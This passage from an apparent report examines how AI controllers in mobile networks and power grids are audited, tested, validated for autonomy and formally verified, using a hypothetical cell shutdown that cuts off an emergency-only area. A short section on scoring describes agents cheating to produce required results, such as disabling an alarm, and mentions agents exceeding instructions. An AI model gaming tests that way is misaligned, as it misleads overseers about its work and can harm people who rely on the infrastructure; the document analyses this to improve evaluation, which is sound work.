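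A second standard, ISO/IEC 42006, covers the certifiers. ISO (2025) describes it as adding requirements to ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for bodies that certify management systems. According to IEC (2025), it is meant to support the competence, consistency and reliability of those who audit against ISO/IEC 42001. BSI's *BS ISO/IEC 42006:2025* (2025), the British edition, gives the newness of the certification market as the reason for specific competence criteria. The concern is sensible, because an experienced information security auditor may know how to inspect access rights but not know what to ask about a model that switches mobile cells into sleep mode. However, a general competence standard for AI auditors doesn't guarantee that a particular auditor understands mobile networks.

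CISA's guidance covers operational technology, meaning the computers that monitor and control physical processes. This clearly includes grid control and data-centre cooling, but an rApp in a mobile network is a less obvious fit. Large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, can invent plausible but false information, so CISA concludes that operators "almost certainly" should not use them to make safety decisions in operational technology. It expects these models to be used mostly in business systems, on exported data, and smaller predictive models to be used nearer to the machinery.

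That advice doesn't rule out all use of language models in network management. An agent that reroutes video traffic makes no safety decision, but an agent allowed to switch off any idle cell makes one whenever that cell is someone's only way to call an ambulance. It is similarly hard to decide what counts as a "safety component" under the AI Act. An auditor who applies the guidance would therefore need to check which cells and switches the agent can access, and not rely on the role the company has assigned to it.

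For AI of any kind, CISA advises operators to limit active control of equipment without a human in the loop, because problems can escalate before staff become aware of them. Several of its other recommendations would make good audit criteria, since someone can check them from documents or by asking for a demonstration:

- The operator logs the AI's inputs and outputs, under an identity distinct from those of people and ordinary machines.
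- It has set thresholds at which a process returns to conventional automation or manual control.
- Its incident plans cover failure of the AI, including how to bypass or replace it.
- Its suppliers must report signs that their AI can give improper advice or take inappropriate action, and the operator can disable AI features itself.

Without a separate identity, an rApp might send commands through an engineer's account, and two years later nobody could tell from the log whether a person had approved the command that cut off the valley.

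In the guidance, CISA also acknowledges that AI decisions can be difficult to trace or explain, which can complicate regulatory audits. It leaves open whether tools for explaining AI are good enough for operational technology, and says that international technical standards for AI mostly assume office and business computing.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has begun work that might fill part of the gap. In April, *Concept Note* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026) announced a profile for critical infrastructure to accompany NIST's general framework for managing AI risk. The profile is to cover needs such as deterministic behaviour, graceful degradation (losing performance gradually instead of failing outright) and fail-safe operation. One example is AI that monitors a plant and is itself "monitored for changes in the environment outside verified regions of validity". In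 the emergency-cell case, that could mean an alert when a mast closes and the network no longer resembles the one on which the supplier tested the rApp.

So far the profile is a two-page plan. Sheh and Stanley ask infrastructure companies to send in use cases, points of confusion and gaps in existing guidance, and no draft appears to have followed by October. NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* page also announces a revision of version 1.0 of the underlying framework. NIST has got further with a separate profile on cybersecurity. Inside Privacy's *NIST Publishes Preliminary Draft of Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence* reports that the profile's examples include power grids that use AI to balance loads. That draft would help an auditor ask who could tamper with the load-balancing model, which is a separate question from how well the model balances loads when no one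 has tampered with it.

### Which criteria bind an operator

| Criteria | Who has to follow them | What can follow from a failed audit |
|---|---|---|
| NERC reliability standards | Grid companies that the standards cover | Mandatory correction, possibly a fine |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Organisations that want the certificate, or have promised it to a customer | Loss of the certificate, perhaps of the contract |
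| CISA guidance | Nobody; the guidance describes itself as voluntary | Nothing under the guidance itself |
| NIST critical-infrastructure profile | Nobody; NIST plans it as practices "to consider" | Nothing under the profile itself |

The only legally binding criteria in the table have no specific rules for AI. Voluntary criteria can become mandatory. Mondaq's *A New Framework For AI Data Center Security* notes that procurement rules require US federal contractors to implement SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of security controls. A grid regulator or a large customer could similarly require the critical-infrastructure profile once it exists. An operator can already bind its suppliers to CISA's recommendations by copying them into a contract.

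Newer American measures on AI audits mostly target organisations other than infrastructure operators. Illinois's new audit duty applies to developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems. In October 2026 NIST, CISA and the National Security Agency published practices for handling incidents in which AI agents exceed their instructions. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* lists independent external auditors among the recommended preparations, and unauthorised manipulation of physical actuators among the incidents covered. The practices are voluntary and mainly address organisations that train or evaluate agents, though organisations that deploy agents can also use them.

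*Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment paper, argues that the adoption of AI in US critical infrastructure is outrunning the ability to guard against its risks. The audit criteria are also lagging behind adoption. An American power company that lets a language model operate switches would be ignoring CISA's advice, but a NERC auditor could not act without finding a breach of some other rule.

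### What a sample of logs can reveal

Even with better criteria, an auditor who checks a small random sample of logs will probably miss rare faults. Suppose an rApp makes a million switching decisions in a year and 1,000 of them are faulty. If the auditor draws 60 logs at random, each has a 99.9% chance of being sound. The chance that all 60 are sound is 0.999^60, or about 94%, which leaves only about a 6% chance of drawing even one faulty decision.

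To raise that chance to 95%, the auditor would need about 3,000 logs. If the auditor finds no faults in a sample of 60, they can say with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 5% of the decisions are faulty. For this rApp, that could still mean nearly 50,000 faulty decisions a year.

Samples of this size are useful in ordinary audits because auditors are usually looking for common procedural failures. If one change in ten lacks a required approval, a sample of 60 records will include at least one such change more than 99% of the time. An audit can therefore give good evidence that a company follows its approval procedure, but almost none about rare mistakes by its controller. Readers of an audit report can easily confuse the two, because the same wording is used for both: the auditor "examined a sample of 60 records and found no exceptions".

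The 6% is also optimistic, because it is correct only if the auditor recognises every faulty decision on sight. If the auditor recognises half of them, the chance of a finding drops to 3%. In the emergency-cell case, the chance could be close to zero at any sample size, because the order followed the specification and only someone who compared the log with a coverage map would see anything wrong.

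Auditors can find faults much more reliably by choosing which decisions to sample. Suppose 20,000 of the million decisions concern cells that are the only ones covering their area, and all 1,000 faults are among them. One decision in 20 within that group is then faulty, so for the same effort as before, a sample of 60 logs from the group has about a 95% chance of including at least one fault. However, the auditor has to build the group from the operator's own record of sole-coverage cells, so the sample will miss any cell that a clerk left off the record, which is the cell that most needs checking. The auditor could build a second list from customer complaints or signal measurements in the area.

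Because the logs are digital, an auditor may not need to sample them. A short script could check all million entries and flag every order that switched off a listed cell. This works well for faults that can be expressed as a rule, but it would miss an odd decision that breaks no written rule. The operator could also run the same check before a cell is switched off, instead of waiting for the auditor.

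### Who chooses and pays the auditor

So far the auditor has been honest. Whether that is realistic depends partly on who does the audit and who pays for it.

Internal auditors are the operator's own employees, ideally from a department that reports to the board and not to the people who run the network. They know the systems, can look at any log in any week, and may hear about a near miss over lunch. But management can shelve their report, and they may share the assumptions of the engineers they audit. Contracted auditors come from outside. Certification to ISO/IEC 42001 works this way, and the operator normally picks the certifier and pays the bill. In a regulator-run audit such as NERC's, the audited company can't choose a more lenient auditor or withhold the fee, because the regional organisations draw their budgets from charges that FERC approves and electricity users ultimately bear.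 The price is that years can pass between visits. (An AI Act provider under internal control needs no outside auditor of any kind.)

ISO/IEC 17021-1 acknowledges that a client's payment for certification is a potential threat to the certifier's impartiality. Nobody seems to have measured how large this threat is in AI certification. The best evidence comes from audits of factory pollution in India.

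Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year experiment with the environmental regulator in Gujarat. Plants with high pollution potential there had to submit an audit every year, and they hired and paid the auditors themselves. As safeguards, audit teams needed recertification every two years and could take on at most 15 plants a year, no firm could audit the same plant more than three years running, and the regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports. Yet plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, while a proper one cost roughly 40,000 at a typical textile plant, so auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

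The sample was 473 plants around two cities, of which the researchers had assigned about half at random to a reformed system. It differed from the old one in four ways:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept that auditor.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work.
3. Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, typically about ten days after the audit.
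4. In the second year, the auditor's pay depended on how closely the audit readings matched the repeated ones, and ranged from 35,000 to 52,500 rupees.

At the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at a sample of plants under the old system, where auditors weren't expecting the checks. For particles in chimney smoke, the auditors had reported 93% of these plants as within the legal limit, but the repeat readings showed that 59% exceeded it. Auditors had reported 73% of the plants at between 75% and 100% of the limit, while the repeat readings found only 19% in that range. Across all pollutants, 29% of the audit readings falsely showed compliance.

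Under the reformed system, false reports of compliance fell by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and Duflo and colleagues found that the same firm reported higher pollution where it had been assigned and centrally paid, so the improvement wasn't simply due to more honest auditors. The plants' average pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary), mostly because the dirtiest plants cleaned up. Some false reporting continued under the reform, with auditors still placing 39% of plants just under the particle limit, compared with 14% in the repeat measurements.

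Duflo and colleagues tested the four changes as one package, so their experiment can't show what random assignment or central payment would achieve alone. They suspect that the changes depend on one another. An assigned auditor with a fixed fee but no fear of a repeat measurement could still take a bribe, and repeat measurements do little good if auditors win business by being lenient. They have non-experimental evidence that the accuracy bonus had an additional effect. They also caution that the findings may not hold in other sectors or countries.

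The failure of the old system in Gujarat is the part of this evidence that applies best to AI audits. Three audits in ten were false even though auditors were certified, their workload was limited and rotation was compulsory. ISO/IEC 42006 raises the competence of certifiers, but that may not prevent false audits, since most of the Gujarat auditors presumably knew how to measure smoke. CISA lets an operator rely on proof that its AI supplier has conducted security audits, but those audits may be unreliable too, because the supplier may have picked the auditor.

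This remedy is harder to apply to AI audits. A second team can measure the same chimney ten days later with the same instrument and compare the two numbers. Whether an operator assesses AI risk adequately is a matter of judgement, and two honest auditors could disagree about it. Some parts of an AI audit can still be repeated. A second auditor could examine the same 60 logs, or test reception in the valley with a phone while the capacity cells are in sleep mode. If the operator has kept the model version and its inputs, the second auditor could also rerun a decision to check whether the log is genuine.

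The plants in Gujarat also had reason to fear an honest report. In the year before the experiment, the regulator had cut off water or electricity to about one plant in ten at least once. Audits against voluntary guidance carry no such penalty, so an operator could read an honest report and change nothing. NERC's regime does have penalties, and the companies it audits neither choose nor pay their auditors, so adding AI criteria there would be more natural than creating a new certificate.

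The Gujarat reform made auditors report what they already knew how to find. It would not have helped with the emergency cell, because nobody lied in that case and the problem was a missing coverage rule.

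## Testing a controller before deployment

A tester runs a controller on a laboratory bench or in a simulated network and measures the result before any customer depends on it, whereas an auditor examines what the controller has already done. Testing could therefore reveal that nobody wrote a coverage rule for the emergency cell. The tester would set up a test network in which one cell alone covers the valley, remove that cell's traffic, let the rApp run, and then try to place a call from the valley.

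Conformance testing, the most established method, uses defined technical tests to check whether a system behaves as a standard specifies. It works well for the messages an rApp exchanges with the network, but much less well for the decisions those messages carry.

### From a requirement to a verdict

When an rApp decides to save energy, its platform sends a policy over an interface called A1 to the platform that hosts the xApps. The O-RAN Alliance, the industry group behind open radio networks, standardised A1. The interface requires the receiver to confirm each valid new policy.

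Engineers turn that requirement into a test purpose, a sentence naming the single behaviour to check. They then write a test case for it, a script with a fixed starting state, input and waiting time. Running the script produces a measurement, which they turn into a verdict using a rule written in advance. The receiver passes if it replies with code 201, the usual web code for "created", and fails if it sends any other reply. If the laboratory's connection breaks first, the verdict is "inconclusive" and the tester runs the script again.

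A learned policy can go through the same steps:

| Step | Test of a protocol | Test of a learned policy |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement | The receiver confirms each valid new policy | The rApp saves energy and keeps data speeds above an agreed limit |
| Test purpose | Check the reply to one well-formed policy | Check what happens when traffic surges after midnight |
| Test case | Send the policy and wait for the reply | Replay a surge on an emulated network 200 times, with users in different places |
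| Measurement | The code in the reply | Energy used, and the share of users below the limit, compared with leaving every cell on |
| Verdict | Pass if the code is 201 | Pass if the share of users below the limit rises by no more than an agreed margin |

Two competent laboratories will nearly always agree on whether a controller follows the protocol, but they could reach opposite verdicts on its learned policy without either making a mistake, because that verdict depends on how much degradation the operator tolerates. For example, the energy-saving loop in *ONDT* raised throughput outage by 3 to 4 percentage points, so it passes if the operator tolerates an increase of 5 points and fails if the operator tolerates only 2.

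A learned policy's task also has many acceptable solutions. On a quiet night, one controller might switch off cells 4 and 7 and another cells 5 and 9, with the same saving and no harm to anyone. A tester who compared both with a reference solution would wrongly fail at least one of them. The tester has to judge the consequences of each decision instead, so somebody has to decide which consequences to measure.

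Sometimes nobody knows in advance what result a test should produce. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), a draft specification on verifying AI systems, gives the example of self-driving cars. Developers have tested them among human drivers, but as more cars drive themselves, the traffic around each car changes and the expected result becomes harder to state.

Testers can find some faults without knowing the right answer by comparing a controller's decisions on two related inputs, a technique called metamorphic testing. If they add traffic to only one cell, the controller should not become more likely to switch that cell off. If they list the cells in a different order, its decision should stay the same. These checks are easy to satisfy, though, since a controller that never switches any cell off passes both.

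### Standards for testing AI

3GPP, the partnership that writes the main mobile standards, covers the management of AI models in TS 28.105, which ETSI (2025) publishes in Europe. Under the specification, a model goes through training, testing on data, and emulation before deployment.

The second stage tests a model's predictions, and the third tests the effects of its decisions. In a test on data, the tester might compare the load the model predicts for a cell on an evening last month with the recorded load. If the cell stayed on that evening, the tester can't learn from the data how switching it off would have affected its users. Emulation lets the model make that decision in an artificial network, where the tester can observe the effects.

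According to 3GPP's *Rel 19 Input to draftCR TS28.105 Update AIML emulation environment*, whoever manages a model "may want" to see its results in environments that emulate the expected conditions "to different extents". This wording doesn't require emulation or specify how closely it must match those conditions. TS 28.105 defines a common emulation function, which is useful when the operator and the supplier are different companies. However, it appears to set no pass mark, so an operator could deploy a model that performed poorly in emulation without breaking the specification.

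Under the O-RAN Alliance's certification programme, approved laboratories issue certificates to products that conform to its interfaces and badges to products that work together. NTIA's *Statement Assistant Secretary Davidson new GCOT principles Open RAN certification*, from the US agency that advises the president on telecoms, describes guidance that several partner governments jointly proposed for such private programmes. These certificates are valuable to operators that mix suppliers, because incompatible equipment is a common and expensive problem. But a certificate for the A1 interface shows only that an order, such as one to switch off the emergency cell, will arrive intact, not that the order is safe.

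The ISO/IEC 42119 series covers AI in any industry. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 2* (2025) applies the older ISO/IEC/IEEE 29119 software-testing series to AI systems and bases the choice of test techniques on the risks. If loss of coverage is a listed risk for an energy-saving rApp, that should lead testers to spend more effort on cells without a neighbour than on cells in a city centre.

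Part 3, the draft with the self-driving example, covers formal methods, simulation and evaluation as complements to testing. In April 2026 ISO/IEC still listed it as unpublished, after sending the final draft back to the committee.

Suraksha P (2024) reported in *MeitY, DoT at work on projects for fair AI development* that India's Telecommunication Engineering Centre had proposed voluntary standards for assessing and rating the robustness of AI in telecom networks. A rating would suit learned policies better than a pass-or-fail test, because robustness comes in degrees and an operator could require a higher rating for riskier uses.

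The US Department of Energy describes a testbed where users can upload AI models for adversarial tests, which are deliberate attempts to make the models fail. The results indicate how likely a model is to behave unsafely or expose sensitive data. They also let a utility compare several models under the same attacks, which is useful even without an agreed threshold. However, these tests concern attacks, and a controller can give an unsafe order without being attacked, as with the order to switch off the emergency cell.

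### What a Level 4 validation examines

Mobile operators advertise their level on the TM Forum's autonomy scale more than any other assessment. The TM Forum can validate an operator's level for one activity, such as energy saving in the radio network.

The assessment is based on a questionnaire. TM Forum's *GB1059H RAN Energy Efficiency Optimization Questionnaire v1.0.0* describes the assessment as process-based. Its nine questions follow the control loop: how the system turns the operator's goal into settings, collects data, predicts traffic, finds problems and their causes, generates and selects solutions, carries them out, and evaluates whether it met the goal. Each question has three or four graded answers. TM Forum's *GB1059L RAN Network Optimization Questionnaire v1.0.0*, which covers a related activity, states the grading principle that option A always stands for the highest level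 of automation and intelligence. The score is a weighted average of the answers.

China Mobile Anhui (2025) is an example of an operator's submission. Its slides contain nine questions, all answered A, and a score of 4. The evidence is screenshots, data tables and log extracts. For example, to support its claim that it collects data automatically, the company shows a table of 172 measurements for its 5G base stations and the 96 data files from one day, one for every 15 minutes. This is good evidence that data arrive on time.

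The first step is a self-evaluation, in which operators may overrate themselves. In TM Forum's *Telco industry further standardizes autonomous network assessment*, Qian Bing of China Telecom predicts that without external review every operator would reach Level 4 by 2025. Later self-assessments suggest his concern was justified, at least for energy saving. Bain & Company's *Is your telco winning the race to autonomous networks* puts the mean self-assessed score for energy saving at 3.9, compared with 1.9 for managing changes to the network.

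The TM Forum introduced its validation service to provide that review. According to TM Forum's *DTW Ignite* (2025), only evaluators who have completed its training may submit an assessment, and the service turns the operator's data into an "independently audited" benchmark. The review makes it harder to claim a function that doesn't exist, but the nine questions are the same, and none covers how often the system makes a harmful decision.

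An operator can score higher by removing a safeguard. On the question about carrying out solutions, the highest-scoring answer is that the system acts without human supervision, and the next is that it acts under supervision. An operator that has an engineer approve every shutdown of a rural cell therefore scores lower than one that lets the system act without approval. This ranking is reasonable for a scale of autonomy, which Andy Tiller of the TM Forum defines in Rakuten Today's *Rakuten Mobile reaches Level 4 autonomy for RAN energy efficiency* (2026) as "how far the network can run without human intervention". However, a network that needs little intervention can still make wrong decisions.

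China Mobile Anhui's system identifies which cells cover the same area and pairs each cell that might sleep with another that can take over. A cell with no partner should therefore be easy to spot, which would help with the emergency cell. But an operator could select cells automatically by a cruder method and still fit the wording of option A.

Entel Peru's *ANL Assessment and evidences GB1059H RAN Energy Efficiency Optimization* (2026) scored 3.39 on the same questionnaire, and its evidence reveals more about failures. One slide logs 16 cases in which the software held back a new energy-saving instruction because service in the cell had become worse. Nine of the entries mention a larger share of phones reporting weak coverage. For the questionnaire, the log supports the claim that the system can trace problems to its own actions. A safety reviewer would want to know how many instructions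 the software issued in total, because 16 bad outcomes would be alarming among 50 instructions but might be acceptable among 50,000.

### Rakuten Mobile's energy saving

Rakuten Mobile (2026) announced in February that the TM Forum had validated its energy-saving system at Level 4, the first such validation in a live open radio network. Its rApps forecast traffic in each cell and reduce or switch off power where few people need it. The company estimates this saves around 20% of the radio network's energy. According to Fierce Network's *Rakuten Mobile’s journey to autonomy traces back to 26‑year‑old academic research*, the system's models use data from roughly 150,000 cells, and people no longer take part in the energy-saving decisions.

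Running such a system in a commercial network is stronger evidence than a laboratory demonstration, because customers would notice frequent mistakes. Rakuten Mobile also has software that monitors delay, data speed and connection stability and corrects anomalies. But the announcement doesn't say how often shutdowns were wrong or how many customers lost service, and the validation did not require either figure.

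A buyer also can't infer a system's benefit from its level. The Danish network company TDC NET reached Level 4 for the same activity with Ericsson's software, and Converge Digest's *Ericsson and TDC NET achieve Level 4 autonomy certification from TM Forum* reports a saving of roughly 5% of the energy needed to transmit a gigabyte, in the part of the network where the software runs. This figure and Rakuten's measure different things, so they don't show that Rakuten's system is four times as good.

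Abdelaziz (2026), one of the people behind Rakuten's platform, sets a stricter standard than the questionnaire. In *How we designed Level 4 autonomy we could trust*, he argues that a loop that meets the requirements "on paper" is not truly Level 4 unless it can explain why it acted, demonstrate that it stayed within its limits, and undo an action safely. He recommends energy saving as a first project because operators can reverse any loss of performance almost instantly. That is true when videos slow down in a city, but not in the valley, where a phone without a signal can't trigger the cell to switch back on.

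### Simulators and digital twins

An rApp tested on a live network could switch off the emergency cell, so testers use simulators. A simulator calculates how a network would respond to the controller's actions, and a digital twin does this for one particular network. ISO/IEC lists several reasons for simulating AI systems that control physical equipment, including safety, quick feedback to developers and the ability to create rare or hostile conditions. For example, a tester can simulate a mast closure, a full stadium and a cut power line in one afternoon.

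The results apply to the real network only as far as the simulator resembles it. Suppose the rApp may switch off a cell if the neighbouring cell reaches every phone with at least −110 dBm, the limit used in Al-Tahmeesschi and colleagues' xApp. The simulator uses a terrain map to estimate a signal of −107 dBm in the valley, but the map leaves out a new warehouse that reduces the signal to −117 dBm. The controller meets the limit in every simulated run, then cuts off phones in the valley on its first night in service.

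Twins tend to be least accurate where accuracy matters most for this case. Operators correct their coverage maps with signal measurements from phones. A busy street produces thousands of these measurements a day, an empty valley produces almost none, and places with no signal produce none. A twin can therefore match the available measurements closely and still be wrong about the valley.

An optimising controller makes the problem worse because it selects the cells where the twin's errors make a shutdown look safe. Suppose there are 100 cells whose neighbours' signal is 5 decibels too weak to replace them, and the twin's estimates of that signal are right on average, with a standard deviation of 5 decibels. For about 16 of the cells, the twin will show a strong enough signal. The controller will switch off those 16 and leave the other 84 on, so every shutdown in this group will be a mistake.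 A supplier who reported only the twin's average error would mislead the operator, even though the figure was accurate.

Entel Peru's log may be an example of such a gap. Before some shutdowns, the company's software predicts coverage quality, energy use and data speed from phone reports taken as often as every ten seconds. Service still got worse in the 16 logged cases. The predictions may have been wrong, or something else may have changed in those cells on the same day.

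Testers can reduce the risk in several ways. They can keep some measurements out of the twin and check whether it predicts them. They can run the controller in many versions of the twin, with slightly weaker signals and slightly heavier traffic, and reject it if small changes cause large failures. They can also connect the controller to live data without letting it act (shadow mode). In shadow mode, the rApp would list the emergency cell among those to switch off, and an engineer who knows the valley could spot it. But testers couldn't see what would have happened afterwards, because the cell stays on.

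The last step before full deployment is a limited rollout in the real network. Abdelaziz describes applying changes first to a small part of the network or only within a set area. This removes the gap between model and network, but only for the cells in the trial. Operators naturally choose trial areas where mistakes do little damage because coverage overlaps, so a successful trial is weak evidence about how the controller will perform in places with sparse coverage, such as a valley with one mast.

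### Testing agents on network and grid tasks

The same problems are more severe for agents built on large language models, because these agents can write their own commands or code instead of choosing among a few settings. Zhou, Ruan and colleagues built a test for them, first published in 2025 as *NetPress* and later as *NetArena*. Its three tasks are planning data-centre capacity, repairing faulty routing, and correcting the rules that control which parts of a cloud application may communicate.

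The software generates new problems on demand and a way to check the answers, so a model can't succeed just because it saw the questions during training. For the routing task, the agent works on an emulated network, where it issues commands and sees their effects. The test records whether the agent solved the problem, whether it did damage along the way, and how long it took. An agent that restores one connection by breaking two others for ten minutes could fail the safety check even if it passes a test of the final state.

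On large, realistic problems, the agents' average scores ranged from 13% to 38%, and the worst result was 3%. The agents used models available in 2025, and newer ones would probably do better. A more lasting result is that a test needs many problems to distinguish between agents. On a small fixed set of questions, the uncertainty ranges around the agents' scores overlapped in 85% of comparisons, so a buyer often couldn't tell which agent was better. The overlap disappeared when the agents were tested on many more generated problems.

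Results from live networks are usually much more positive than benchmark scores. TM Forum describes how the Indonesian operator Indosat Ooredoo Hutchison uses language-model agents to find and handle faults. The operator reports 20% fewer major incidents and a 20% improvement in repair times. These figures don't contradict the benchmark scores, because the benchmark tests an agent working alone on hard problems, while the operator's figures cover a whole organisation in which people, other software and ordinary maintenance also affected the outcome. Readers also can't tell from the operator's before-and-after figures how many faults the agents misdiagnosed.

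The EU-funded project AI4REALNET develops AI assistants for power grids, railways and air traffic, and tests them on open simulators. Its grid simulator, Grid2Op, lets an agent switch lines and change the output of power stations while demand varies. The run ends early if the agent lets the grid collapse. There is no single correct sequence of switching operations, so the simulator scores the effect on the grid, much as the table above does for the rApp.

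A Grid2Op run that simulates a week in five-minute steps contains 2,016 decisions. For most purposes, a successful run is closer to one successful test than to 2,016, because each decision starts from the grid that the previous one left behind, under the same weather and the same demand forecast.

### How the scoring changes the verdict

Even with a good simulator and many runs, a test's result can depend on how testers count the runs. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task that the model completes in half of its attempts, based on how long the task takes a skilled person. Its June 2026 figures for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depend on how it counts runs in which the model cheated.

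An agent's measured success rate depends on how testers count cheating. In a hypothetical test, an agent solves 50 of 100 tasks honestly, fails 30, and cheats to get the required result on the other 20. Its success rate is 50% if testers count cheating as failure, 62.5% if they exclude those runs, and 70% if they accept the results. An operator should normally prefer the first figure, because cheating can do more harm than doing nothing, for example if an agent asked to clear an alarm disables it instead.

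An energy-saving controller can score well on a badly chosen measure even if it wasn't built to exploit the test. Suppose 95 phones in an area receive 20 megabits per second and five phones at the edge receive 2. The average is 19.1. If the controller switches off the only cell that can serve those five, the average over connected phones rises to 20. A test that uses this average would give the controller a better score for cutting people off. Counting each disconnected phone as zero would instead lower the average to 19.

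The weights given to different measurements also matter. Entel Peru's software combines seven measurements into one score to assess the effect of its last energy-saving step. In the example on the company's slides, download speed counts for half the score, dropped calls for 15%, and the two measures of whether phones can connect for 10% each. With these weights, faster downloads could partly hide a rise in failed connections. To reduce this risk, the software also checks each important measurement separately and backs off if any of them falls unusually far below its recent average, whatever the combined score.

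The TM Forum questionnaire has the same sensitivity on a smaller scale. China Mobile Anhui gives two sets of weights for the nine questions, one adding up to 100% and the other to 110%. A company with nine top marks gets the same score under both, provided the weighted total is divided by the sum of the weights. But if a B were worth 3 points, a single B for finding energy-saving problems would give a score of 3.9 under the first set and about 3.8 under the second.

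### How many clean trials a claim needs

Suppose the test network is accurate, the scoring is sensible and the controller makes no mistakes at all. How much has the operator learned? The arithmetic is the same as for the auditor's sample of logs: if a controller fails in a share *p* of its decisions, the chance that *n* independent trials all succeed is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To claim with 95% confidence that *p* lies below some limit, the tester needs so many clean trials that a controller exactly at the limit would have had only a 5% chance of producing them:

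(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *n* = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*), which is about 3/*p* for small *p*.

For a limit of 1 failure in 100,000 decisions, this comes to about 300,000 trials. If one failure occurs along the way, the number rises to about 474,000. How long that takes depends on the controller:

| Decisions by one controller | Time for 300,000 decisions |
|---|---|
| One a second | 3.5 days |
| One a minute | 7 months |
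| One an hour | 34 years |
| One a day | 820 years |

Fast loops such as radio scheduling are therefore easy to test by this measure, but slow ones such as nightly shutdowns are impractical to test on a single cell. An operator with 10,000 cells could collect 300,000 nightly decisions in a month. A simulator could produce that many in minutes, but the test would then measure only the failure rate in the simulator.

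The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent, which they rarely are. The 300,000 decisions that a fast controller makes in 3.5 days cover three or four nights, probably in one season and without a storm. Ten thousand cells observed in one month share the same software, holidays and weather. Such trials provide less evidence than the same number of independent trials would, and nobody can say exactly how much less.

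Rare situations need separate tests, just as they need a separate sample in an audit. Suppose one shutdown decision in 10,000 concerns a sole-coverage cell. Then 300,000 random trials include only about 30 such decisions. If the rApp passes every trial, the tester can say with 95% confidence that its overall failure rate is below 1 in 100,000, but only that it fails in fewer than about 10% of decisions on sole-coverage cells. People in the valley would have very little reason to feel reassured by the overall rate. Running 3,000 clean trials on these cells alone would lower the 10% limit to 1 in 1,000.

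None of these limits is specific to AI. Butler and Finelli (1993), two NASA researchers, examined them in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. Critical aircraft systems may have to fail less than once in a billion hours. By the formula above, testing a single system to that standard would take about 3 billion hours without a failure, or some 340,000 years. Butler and Finelli also rejected a popular alternative, in which separate teams write their own versions of the program and the versions vote on the output. The combined failure rate is tiny if the versions fail independently, but testers can't establish that independence without the same impossible amount of testing.

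According to Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, if the only evidence about a system is a period of failure-free operation, the chance that it will get through another period of the same length without failing is only about one half. A controller known only to have run for a month without a wrong shutdown therefore has roughly even odds of doing so for another month, and retraining the model weakens even that inference. Littlewood and Strigini found that other evidence, such as mathematical proof or a good record with similar systems, can strengthen a claim about dependability, but not enough to justify the most extreme claims.

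Most infrastructure decisions don't need to meet aircraft standards. For a controller that spreads video traffic between cells, 1 failure in 1,000 may be acceptable, and 3,000 well-chosen trials can support a claim that it meets that limit. Ericsson reports that its software makes 100 million inferences a day, and at that volume even a limit of 1 failure in 100,000 would allow 1,000 faulty inferences a day.

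## Proving properties of the controller or of the network it configures

Formal verification is mathematical proof that a model of a system satisfies a property in every case the model covers, including combinations of measurements that no tester would think to try. Within the model, this is a stronger guarantee than any test can give, because even a million trials without a failure leave some cases untested. The guarantee does not extend to cases outside the model.

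Engineers can use formal verification to prove that a controller's neural network never produces a forbidden output, or they can leave the AI unexamined and prove that the configuration it proposes is safe. A proof about the controller holds for all its decisions until someone retrains it, whereas verifying configurations requires a new proof for each decision.

### How a solver searches for a counterexample

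A neural network is a function *f* that turns a list of measurements *x* into an output *f*(*x*), such as a power setting. Engineers choose the set *X* of inputs they want to cover and the set *S* of outputs they consider safe. They then try to prove that *f*(*x*) lies in *S* for every *x* in *X*.

*X* usually contains infinitely many inputs, so engineers cannot test them all. Instead, they use a program called a solver to search for a counterexample, an input in *X* whose output lies outside *S*. If the solver finds one, the property is false and the engineers have a concrete case to study. If it shows that none exists, the property is proved.

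The search is feasible because common neural networks consist of simple pieces. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs. Many neurons then apply a function called ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. A ReLU neuron therefore has only two modes, and once the solver has fixed the mode of every neuron, the network becomes a linear formula, which computers handle easily.

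A toy controller measures traffic *x*, between 0 and 3, and sets a transmitter's power to *f*(*x*) = ReLU(*x*) − ReLU(*x* − 1). The power must never exceed 2. Bound propagation, a quick method, computes the range of each term. The first lies between 0 and 3 and the second between 0 and 2, so *f* lies between −2 and 3. The upper bound is above 2, so this neither proves nor refutes the property. The estimate is loose because it combines the largest first term with the smallest second term, and no single *x* produces both.

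The solver can now split the problem according to the mode of the second neuron:

- If *x* is at most 1, the second term is 0, so *f*(*x*) = *x*, which is at most 1.
- If *x* is more than 1, *f*(*x*) = *x* − (*x* − 1) = 1.

The power never exceeds 2 in either case, so the property holds for every *x* between 0 and 3. The first neuron needs no split because *x* is never negative.

Marabou, a solver that several of the studies below use, works in much the same way. According to *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra* (2024), it solves the linear part of the problem and checks whether the solution satisfies every ReLU constraint. If not, it splits a neuron into its two modes and repeats the process. With unlimited time, such a search always ends in a proof or a counterexample.

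Exact methods can be slow because each extra neuron can double the number of combinations of active and inactive neurons. A network with 48 ReLU neurons has up to 2^48 combinations, about 280 trillion. Solvers avoid checking most of them individually by using bound propagation to discard large groups at once, but they still often run out of time. *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis* (2026) notes that exact methods can be difficult to scale to deeper networks and to systems with many variables. Bound propagation alone is faster, but it may be inconclusive, as it was for the toy controller.

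Rounding errors can lead solvers to a wrong conclusion. *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022) extends the solver Marabou to record the justification for its steps, which a separate program can check.

### What solvers found in learned network controllers

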